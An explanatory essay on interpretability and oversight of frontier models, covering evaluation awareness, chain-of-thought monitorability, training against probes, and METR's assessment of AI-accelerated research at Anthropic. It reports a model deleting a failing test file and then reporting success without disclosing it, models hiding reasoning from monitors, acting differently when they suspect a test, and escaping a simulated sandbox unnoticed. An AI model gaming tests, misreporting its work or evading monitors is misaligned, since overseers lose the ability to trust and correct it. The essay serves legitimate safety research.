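Developers report their tests of a new model in a system card. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic used the model's internals to check how far to trust its good behaviour. In one test, a simulated user seemed to be at risk of self-harm. The model treated the user as a real person in distress in its written reasoning, but the text produced from its activations described an "AI safety test scenario" and an assistant under evaluation. *Evaluation Awareness*, a set of notes on the card, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, the internals suggested that the model suspected a test without saying so.

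A model might behave well when it suspects it is being tested and worse in real use. To estimate the difference, Anthropic found three directions in the activations of an earlier version of the model, representing awareness of being tested, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. The researchers repeated the behavioural tests while weakening each direction. They also steered with directions for unrelated contrasts, such as a train arriving or leaving, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

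Misbehaviour increased moderately. Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased most, while deception and power-seeking changed little. Even with the directions weakened, the model misbehaved less often than Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 normally did. Behavioural tests alone had made the model look somewhat safer than it was, and the experiment showed roughly by how much.

The estimate depends on what the directions represent. Directions that represent being tested may also represent distrust of the user, since many tests imitate people with bad intentions. If so, weakening them would make the model more likely to help with misuse even if it never behaved differently in tests, and the estimate would overstate the problem.

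Internals can also suggest why a model broke a rule. During training, Mythos Preview had to make five failing software tests pass without modifying any test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying it. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. Someone could have caught this by comparing the files. But the text from the model's activations also referred to a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests", and an SAE feature linked to knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion.

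This changes the likely fix, because clearer instructions help a model that has misunderstood, but one that understands and looks for a loophole needs different training. In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about the model's occasional reckless or destructive actions. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware of transgressing while it acted.

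The evidence about graders in the deleted-file case is weaker. The instructions said that most of the reward would come from passing the tests, so the autoencoder may have inferred the topic of grading from the context. No SAE feature specifically for graders was active, although Anthropic suspects that its SAEs were too limited to have one. Anthropic also didn't test whether any of these hidden thoughts affected the model's behavior.

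The incidents were rare in the finished model. *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that nearly all the severe ones involved earlier internal versions. The findings therefore served mainly to guide development and to judge how much to trust the other tests.

By November 2026, Anthropic was using an AI investigator with interpretability tools to review test transcripts on a larger scale. The investigator judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the model's system card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model that suspects a test could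 become more careful, or it could take a reckless action because it believes the consequences aren't real. The steering experiment on Mythos Preview is closer to what overseers need, because it measured a change in behaviour.

### Why written reasoning is becoming less reliable

How useful it is to read a model's internals also depends on what overseers can learn without doing so. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a typical monitor today is another AI model that reads an agent's actions and written reasoning. AISI calls a system monitorable to the extent that people can tell from such evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

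In a May 2026 report based on 25 expert interviews, AISI warned that oversight could deteriorate as models improve. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported in December that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the main figures.

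A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning can't detect steps the model doesn't write down. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem models could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still have difficulty doing this over tens of thousands of words, and the tests don't show how often models leave content out without being told to.

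In another experiment, models were told to escape from a sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest simulated sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complex actions.

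Some models also respond to the monitoring itself. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they knew they were being monitored. In AISI's tests, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

These trends make other sources of evidence more valuable. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning catches 90 of 100 harmful plans, and a tool that reads activations catches half of the rest, adding 5 detections. If the monitor later catches only 50 plans, the same tool adds 25 detections without having improved. But the tool might also get worse. Activation oracles, for example, do best when the answer is already apparent from the text, and they have less text to work from when models reason longer without writing it down.

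Progress in design may be one cause of the decline. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied how models acquire the ability to reason without writing. Lower perplexity before post-training and some changes to the architecture improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could help a model control what its written reasoning reveals. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

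H3, gated attention and most automated architecture searches were also meant to lower perplexity. An AI system that finds a better architecture, whether through interpretability or trial and error, may therefore unintentionally make its successors harder to monitor. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves.

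### When a measurement becomes a training target

Developers could train models on what interpretability tools find, for example by penalising a model whenever a probe flags deception. Manheim objected that this may select for models that hide their goals from the probe.

Suppose that a model's activations have two entries and that the probe reads only the first. Deceiving a user earns the model a reward of 1, and the developers subtract 2 whenever the probe detects deception:

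| Model's behaviour | Activation | Reward for the task | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deceptive, detected | (1, 0) | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Deceptive, undetected | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model that represents its deception in the second entry gets the highest total. Training may stop at honesty if small changes lead there more easily, but if it finds the third option, the developers end up with a deceptive model and a probe that detects nothing. They would have been better off with the original model, because they could detect its deception.

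Critics of Goodfire's plan to choose what a model learns from each training example object that training on a model's internals can reward internals that merely look good. They say that choosing among the readable parts of a gradient avoids the problem with penalising a probe only if people can identify and correctly interpret all the parts. Otherwise, they argue, training pressure moves into the parts people don't understand. Some critics also defend the slow routine that Goodfire wants to improve on, which is to train a model, test it and try again. That routine doesn't train on the model's internals, so it doesn't directly reward them for merely looking good.

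Goodfire agrees that a simple version of training against a probe fails. Its first answer is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the original model, as it did in its experiment on hallucinations. Goodfire says this kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. To its surprise, the probe could also still detect hallucinations in the trained model's own activations.

Running the probe on a frozen copy prevents the model being trained from disguising its own activations. The probe can then detect a false claim in the model's text, but not a plan that exists only in the trained model's activations. The model could also learn to write false claims that the probe misses when the copy reads them. The evidence that the probe kept working comes from Goodfire itself and concerns hallucinations, which leave traces in the text. It would be more informative to plant concealed deception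 in a model, train the model against one tool, and measure how well that tool and several others detect the deception before and after the training.

Goodfire's other answer is to use different tools for training and testing. Methods used in training run on every example, so they need to take little compute, as SAEs do. Developers could keep slower methods, such as activation oracles and interpretability agents, for the final test. This would preserve part of Amodei's proposal to use interpretability as an independent check. Goodfire acknowledges that such solutions need extensive testing before anyone uses them in training a frontier model. It also points out that the most successful tools rely on the same assumption about how models represent concepts, so several of them might fail at once on a model that violated it.

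AuditBench gives some reason for caution. KTO training penalised models for confessing in words and didn't target any interpretability tool. Yet after this training, white-box tools went from helping the auditing agent to making it slightly worse on the models that had learned from documents. Training against verbal confessions may therefore have also weakened the evidence from white-box tools. Part of the drop may instead have occurred because the agent confirms its hypotheses by talking to the model, which is harder when the model admits less.

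The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes defends some forms of training on internals by comparing them with human compassion. People feel bad when they believe that a distant friend is suffering, so their innate reward system seems to respond to particular states of their learned picture of the world. A brain could in principle learn to avoid the bad feeling by believing that everyone is fine, but compassion usually survives into old age. Byrnes concludes that an AI could have a similar design, but accepts that some other ways of basing rewards on interpretability would make matters worse. He thinks that distinguishing the good ways from the bad requires a theory of AI design that is probably quite different from Goodfire's work. The comparison shows that such a reward can be stable in at least one kind of mind. It is less reassuring about language models, and even people sometimes avoid learning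 about suffering that they would have to care about.

Keeping a tool out of training doesn't fully protect it either. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate models are deceptive and an audit catches 18 of them. Only 2 of the 82 models that pass are deceptive, but the audit can't catch those two. If an automated system builds its next candidates from the models that passed, the new models may inherit whatever let those two pass, and the same audit would then catch a smaller share of the deceptive ones. A faster design loop repeats this selection more often, so overseers would have to keep developing new tests.

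AI-written explanations can themselves mislead overseers, and Barez and colleagues list false confidence from a partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of interpretability.

### Planted and natural faults

Nearly all the success rates for auditors come from faults that researchers planted, because otherwise nobody would know the right answer. Such faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its representations. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that an agent that compared activations before and after such training was much better at inferring what the training was about than an agent that only questioned the model. A fault that develops gradually throughout training may be spread more widely, and there may be no otherwise identical model without the fault for comparison.

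Some tests are also easy in other ways. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person and an auditing agent examined five models. They correctly identified the three that had learned to sabotage Anthropic and cleared the two harmless ones, but those three models had not been trained to hide their sabotage. Jordan Taylor (personal comment, May 2026) thinks that auditors can usually find hidden goals that researchers have designed into a model, provided the model is aware of them, but that today's tests may be "easy-mode".

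Natural faults can also be easier to find than planted ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to confess, whereas anyone who checked could have noticed the deleted test file. The language switching in Opus 4.6 and the rule-breaking in Mythos Preview show that examining a model's internals can help explain natural faults, but in both cases the model had already done something visibly wrong. Nobody knows how many other faults these audits missed, so there is no success rate for natural faults to compare with the 42% or the 58%.

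## Company records of AI-built AI, and what interpretability adds to the pace

The evidence on how much interpretability speeds up AI development comes from companies' records of how fast their models improve, and from what their staff think is responsible for that speed. Researchers can't run a controlled test because no company will build its next model twice, once with interpretability tools and once without. Auditing is easier to test, since researchers can plant a fault in a model and count how many auditors find it.

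### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence concerns Anthropic. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the company's internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

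The main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the scores rose before and after October 2025:

speed-up = points gained per year after October 2025 / points gained per year before

Recent progress was 1.9 times as fast as earlier progress. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) puts the trend on METR's graph at 29 points a year. If that is the recent slope, the earlier one was about 15 points a year.

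The result depends on which models go into the calculation and how the benchmarks are weighted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz acknowledges that someone who looks only at public models could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept its old pace. Recent internal models make that argument harder to believe, but dprkay found that a jump followed by a moderately steeper slope also fits the data well.

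| Data or assumption | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 |
| Same analysis, 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's fit with a jump at Mythos | 1.63, plus the jump |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR suggests that the figure is lower when all developers are included either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, which would make the later rise look larger.

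Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times, and the team was not unanimous. The restriction to well-specified tasks matters because benchmarks can give high scores to work that people would reject. METR's *Notes* record its March 2026 finding that project maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a standard test.

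METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI supplies 80% of the increase, then without AI's help Anthropic would still be working about 1.2 times as fast as before. That is simple accounting based on a subjective estimate, and Anthropic's own staff had no consensus on AI's share.

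Staff gave ordinary reasons. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

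METR mostly described AI that helps people do research. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

Anthropic's public estimates had been slightly lower. In August it said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version of the same document to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 for one indicator. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

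### Anthropic's own measurements

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

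Such polls may be unreliable. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and wording, and partly because people are poor at estimating how much AI helps them.

The count of merged code is more objective but harder to convert into an estimate of research output. METR researcher Kwa (2026) argued that eight times as much code implies that individual researchers get more than twice as much done, provided the code is as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree. The answer depends on how much research output increases with code. If output is proportional to code^a, with everything else fixed, eight times as much code doubles output when a is one third and raises it by 23% when a is one tenth.

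In one Anthropic test that doesn't rely on self-reports, Claude receives code that trains a small model and has to make the code run faster without failing the correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats, the kind of trial and error that AlphaEvolve used on Google's training code.

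Claude also diagnoses faults by trial and error. When a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and very little explanation. Claude tested one environment setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two or three days. The fault was in the software around the model, so reading the model's activations would not have helped.

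Choosing what to try next is closer to the judgement that interpretability is supposed to improve. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn in an investigation, such as finding out why a model scored badly. It showed Claude only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second Claude, which knew how the investigation had ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, this doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general.

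The company says most progress is incremental. Developers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude now does much of this work. On this account, a better understanding of a model's internals could help with the fixing, but progress is accelerating mainly because attempts are becoming cheaper and faster.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* added a regular set of figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to have outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures. Publishing measures of automation and oversight together is useful because a company could double its automation without improving its oversight.

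### What silence about interpretability proves

In these accounts, Anthropic and its staff credit coding agents, more experiments and hiring. None of the causes they give is a discovery about a model's internals. Bot Mutiny's detailed summary of METR's assessment doesn't mention interpretability.

This would be better evidence if Anthropic had not controlled what METR could publish. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said its aim was to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers, which would include a way to train models better by reading their activations.

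Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone starts with a 20% belief that interpretability was a major cause of the acceleration. If it was, and Anthropic had redacted nothing, the published evidence might have mentioned it with a probability of 80%. Hearing nothing would then reduce the belief to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5%

If redaction cuts the chance of a mention to 10%, hearing nothing reduces the belief only to

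(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8) ≈ 18%

So the lack of any mention of interpretability in the redacted assessment is very weak evidence that it didn't contribute. Its absence from the June essay is slightly stronger evidence, because Anthropic chose its own examples and could have mentioned a contribution from interpretability without revealing the method. But a company protecting a technique may not want to disclose that it exists.

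METR's division of credit also makes any contribution from interpretability hard to see, because it doesn't separate insight into models from ordinary coding. If an SAE were used to find a fault in training, the gain would count towards AI's 80% if Claude did the work, and towards the 20% that METR attributes to other factors if a person did.

Anthropic has published much of its interpretability research, including the natural language autoencoder that its auditors use. This suggests that the company doesn't see most of the work as a commercial secret. It may still withhold the part that improves training. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions by saying that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster, but he acknowledged that redacting them made METR's work harder to check.

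### Where interpretability researchers put their effort

Companies have been more open about what their interpretability teams are trying to do. For years, Anthropic's team aimed to break neural networks down into understandable components and explain how these produce behaviour. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), published on December 3, Lindsey explains that the team has since turned to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

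Part of the reason is that written reasoning has become a less reliable guide to what models are doing. Anthropic's models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. The team's two main applications are monitoring for misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but turning activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors, but Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

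Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith, Neel Nanda and others on the team describe a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. The team now picks problems that matter directly for making advanced AI go well, favours those where its skills give it an advantage, and checks its progress with experiments.

Both changes make the 2023 scenario of an AI that rewrites itself as readable code seem further off, because that scenario depends on recovering whole algorithms from a network, and these teams now emphasise that kind of research less. A monitor can be useful without recovering whole algorithms. For example, an auditor who finds that a model represented its action as breaking a rule doesn't need to know how the model's layers computed this.

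The teams' aims are weaker evidence about what their tools will do. Anthropic's team also wants to predict how training will shape a model's alignment. A method that can predict whether a dataset will cause a model to flatter people could probably also predict whether it will make the model worse at mathematics. Tracing unwanted behaviour to its cause can likewise improve quality as well as safety, since the untranslated answers in Claude's training data were as much a quality fault as a safety problem.

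Goodfire deliberately works on interpretability for both safety and better training. OpenAI held talks with the company about an acquisition or partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in the work of Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher who is now at Goodfire. The talks show that a leading developer thought the research might be worth paying for, but not whether it wanted the tools for safety, better training or both.

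Compute allocation would be better evidence than statements of purpose. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped this part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion. That leaves the company's own September figures. In any case, a split between capabilities and safety would have to count dual-use work such as interpretability as one or the other.

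### AI agents as safety researchers

How quickly oversight advances will also depend on how well AI agents do safety research. In an experiment Anthropic published in April, Claude agents worked on using a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Results were scored on a scale from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents recovered 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models at production scale, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Much of interpretability lacks clear scoring, so the experiment is better evidence of how fast agents can work than of whether they can judge an explanation.

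Audits are especially hard to score because an auditor may find nothing either because the model is safe or because the auditor was careless. Developers can check an auditing agent by giving it models with planted faults, as AuditBench does. But an agent that recognises a planted fault as a test might work harder on it than on a real audit. METR reported in November 2026 that recent models were increasingly able to distinguish tests of alignment from tests of capability, often because the setting looked fake.

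### How much one faster task can add

Even a very good tool has a limited effect if researchers spend little time on the work it speeds up. Suppose that a task takes a share s of research time and a tool makes it k times as fast. The rest of the work still takes 1 − s, and the task now takes s/k, so the total speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If diagnosing models takes 5% of research time and a tool makes it ten times as fast, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.95 + 0.005), or about 1.05. The shares below are illustrative, since no company has published how much time its researchers spend diagnosing models.

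| Share of research time | Task twice as fast | Task ten times as fast | Task takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 15% | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| 30% | 1.18 | 1.37 | 1.43 |

The effect on AI capability is smaller again, because research labour is only one of the things that progress depends on. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, set out the relationship in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it. To improve that efficiency, researchers need both labour and compute for experiments. In her simple model these are equally important, so progress in software is proportional to

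√(labour × experiment compute)

Cotra used this to work backwards from METR's result. If software supplied half of all progress before and growth in training compute hasn't changed, software has to improve three times as fast to double the total. If it supplied two thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3. Because of the square root, labour then has to become 4 to 9 times as productive. Since the easiest improvements run out sooner when research goes faster, she guesses the figure is now about 10, though it could plausibly be much higher or lower. This is close to the 12-fold gain staff reported in the informal polls.

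Under the same model, a 5% gain in labour from interpretability would make software improve √1.05 times as fast, or about 2.5% faster. If software supplies half of all progress, capability would grow little more than 1% faster. An effect of that size would be undetectable in METR's data, where reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9.

Saving compute looks more promising. Goodfire's forecasts of what a model will learn from a dataset could help with this, as could its probe rewards, which take little compute. If a fifth of all experiment compute goes to training runs that fail for reasons a tool could have predicted, avoiding them would leave 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 times as much compute for useful experiments. Software would then improve √1.25 times as fast, or about 12% faster, and capability would grow about 6% faster. The one-fifth figure is invented, though, and a company could avoid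 some of the same failures by first trying each run on a small model.

The share s can also change. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, of which 5 go to diagnosing the model. If AI makes the other 95 hours of work ten times as fast, the project takes 9.5 + 5 = 14.5 hours, and diagnosis rises from 5% of the time to 34%. Making diagnosis ten times as fast then reduces the total to 10 hours, a speed-up of 1.45, compared with 1.05 before AI accelerated the other work. A tool that adds little to research today could therefore matter much more after AI has automated the rest of the work.

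Human checks also take up a larger share of the time as AI speeds up the rest of the work. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. A company might hardly notice safety checks that took 5 hours out of 100. If the other 95 hours of work shrank to 9.5, those checks would take 5 hours out of 14.5, and the company would have a reason to automate or shorten them. Automated interpretability could make the checks faster, which would protect oversight but also remove a limit on the pace of development.

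### Whether the growth feeds itself

These calculations give the effect of a tool at one moment. The older argument about self-improvement is about what happens when each gain makes the next one easier, and economists represent this with a growth model. Let A be AI capability and R the amount of research input, such as labour and experiment compute:

growth rate of A = c × A^(−β) × R^λ

The constant c sets the scale, β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises, and λ measures how much extra research input helps.

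Suppose first that people do all the research and that R grows at a steady rate n because companies hire staff and buy computers. For A to grow at a steady rate g, the increasing difficulty has to cancel the increasing research input, so βg = λn and

g = λn / β

A one-off tool that multiplies R by m doesn't change the long-run growth rate of A. It multiplies the growth rate by m^λ at first, but A then rises faster, so improvements get harder to find sooner and the rate returns to λn/β. A ends up m^(λ/β) times as high as it would have been without the tool.

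With illustrative values of λ = 0.5, β = 1 and n = 40% a year, A grows at 20% a year. A tool that raises research input by 5% temporarily lifts this to 20.5%. A eventually settles about 2.5% higher than it would have been without the tool, a gain of about six weeks of progress. A one-off gain can be much larger if the tool is more powerful. One that multiplied research input by ten would bring progress forward by almost six years.

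The model also explains why Cotra thinks AI's help must keep increasing just to hold the new pace. Doubling g permanently requires research input to grow twice as fast, and the human workforce isn't growing that fast.

Now suppose that AI does the research, so that R rises with capability as A^φ. The growth rate becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λφ − β)

If λφ is greater than β, every gain in capability makes growth faster. If λφ is smaller, growth slows down even though AI is improving AI. With λ = 0.5, β = 1 and φ = 1.8, the exponent λφ − β is −0.1, and each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by about 7%. A one-off interpretability tool raises c but not the exponent, so growth is faster at every level of A but still slows as A rises.

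If a tool instead improves as A rises, multiplying research input by A^0.4, the exponent becomes 0.5 × (1.8 + 0.4) − 1 = 0.1, and each doubling of A now raises the growth rate by about 7%. Automated interpretability might be such a tool, since a more capable model should also be better at analysing models. But it would have to add 32% to research input with every doubling of capability, whereas a tool that only speeds up 5% of research time can never add more than about 5% in total. If diagnosis had grown to 34% of research time, making it instantaneous would add 53%, enough for about one and a half doublings. To sustain the pace beyond that, the tool would have to take over other kinds of research work.

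Yudkowsky's argument about insight applies instead to β, which would be lower if insight keeps improvements from running out as quickly. If β fell from 1 to 0.85 in the example with φ = 1.8, the exponent would go from −0.1 to 0.05, and growth would become self-reinforcing without any faster labour. H3 and the other results so far look more like one-off gains. Showing a lower β would require interpretability to keep producing new designs after trial and error had slowed.

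This simplified model treats labour and compute as partly interchangeable, but ten times as many ideas may be of little use to a company that lacks the compute to test them. AI can supply labour more easily than it can supply chips. If only labour rises with capability and the two count equally, φ is half as large as it would be if both rose at the same rate. In July 2026, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham asked in work for METR whether feedback from AI to AI research could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that when METR assessed Anthropic in November, it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

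Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR's public graph can't show whether it will compound, because it only compares the average slope before October 2025 with the average slope after. A large one-off gain from coding agents would raise the slope for a while, and so would the first year of compounding growth. To tell them apart, outsiders would need to see whether the slope keeps rising over the next several models. To work out how interpretability contributed, they would also need to know what researchers changed in each model and what led them to try it.
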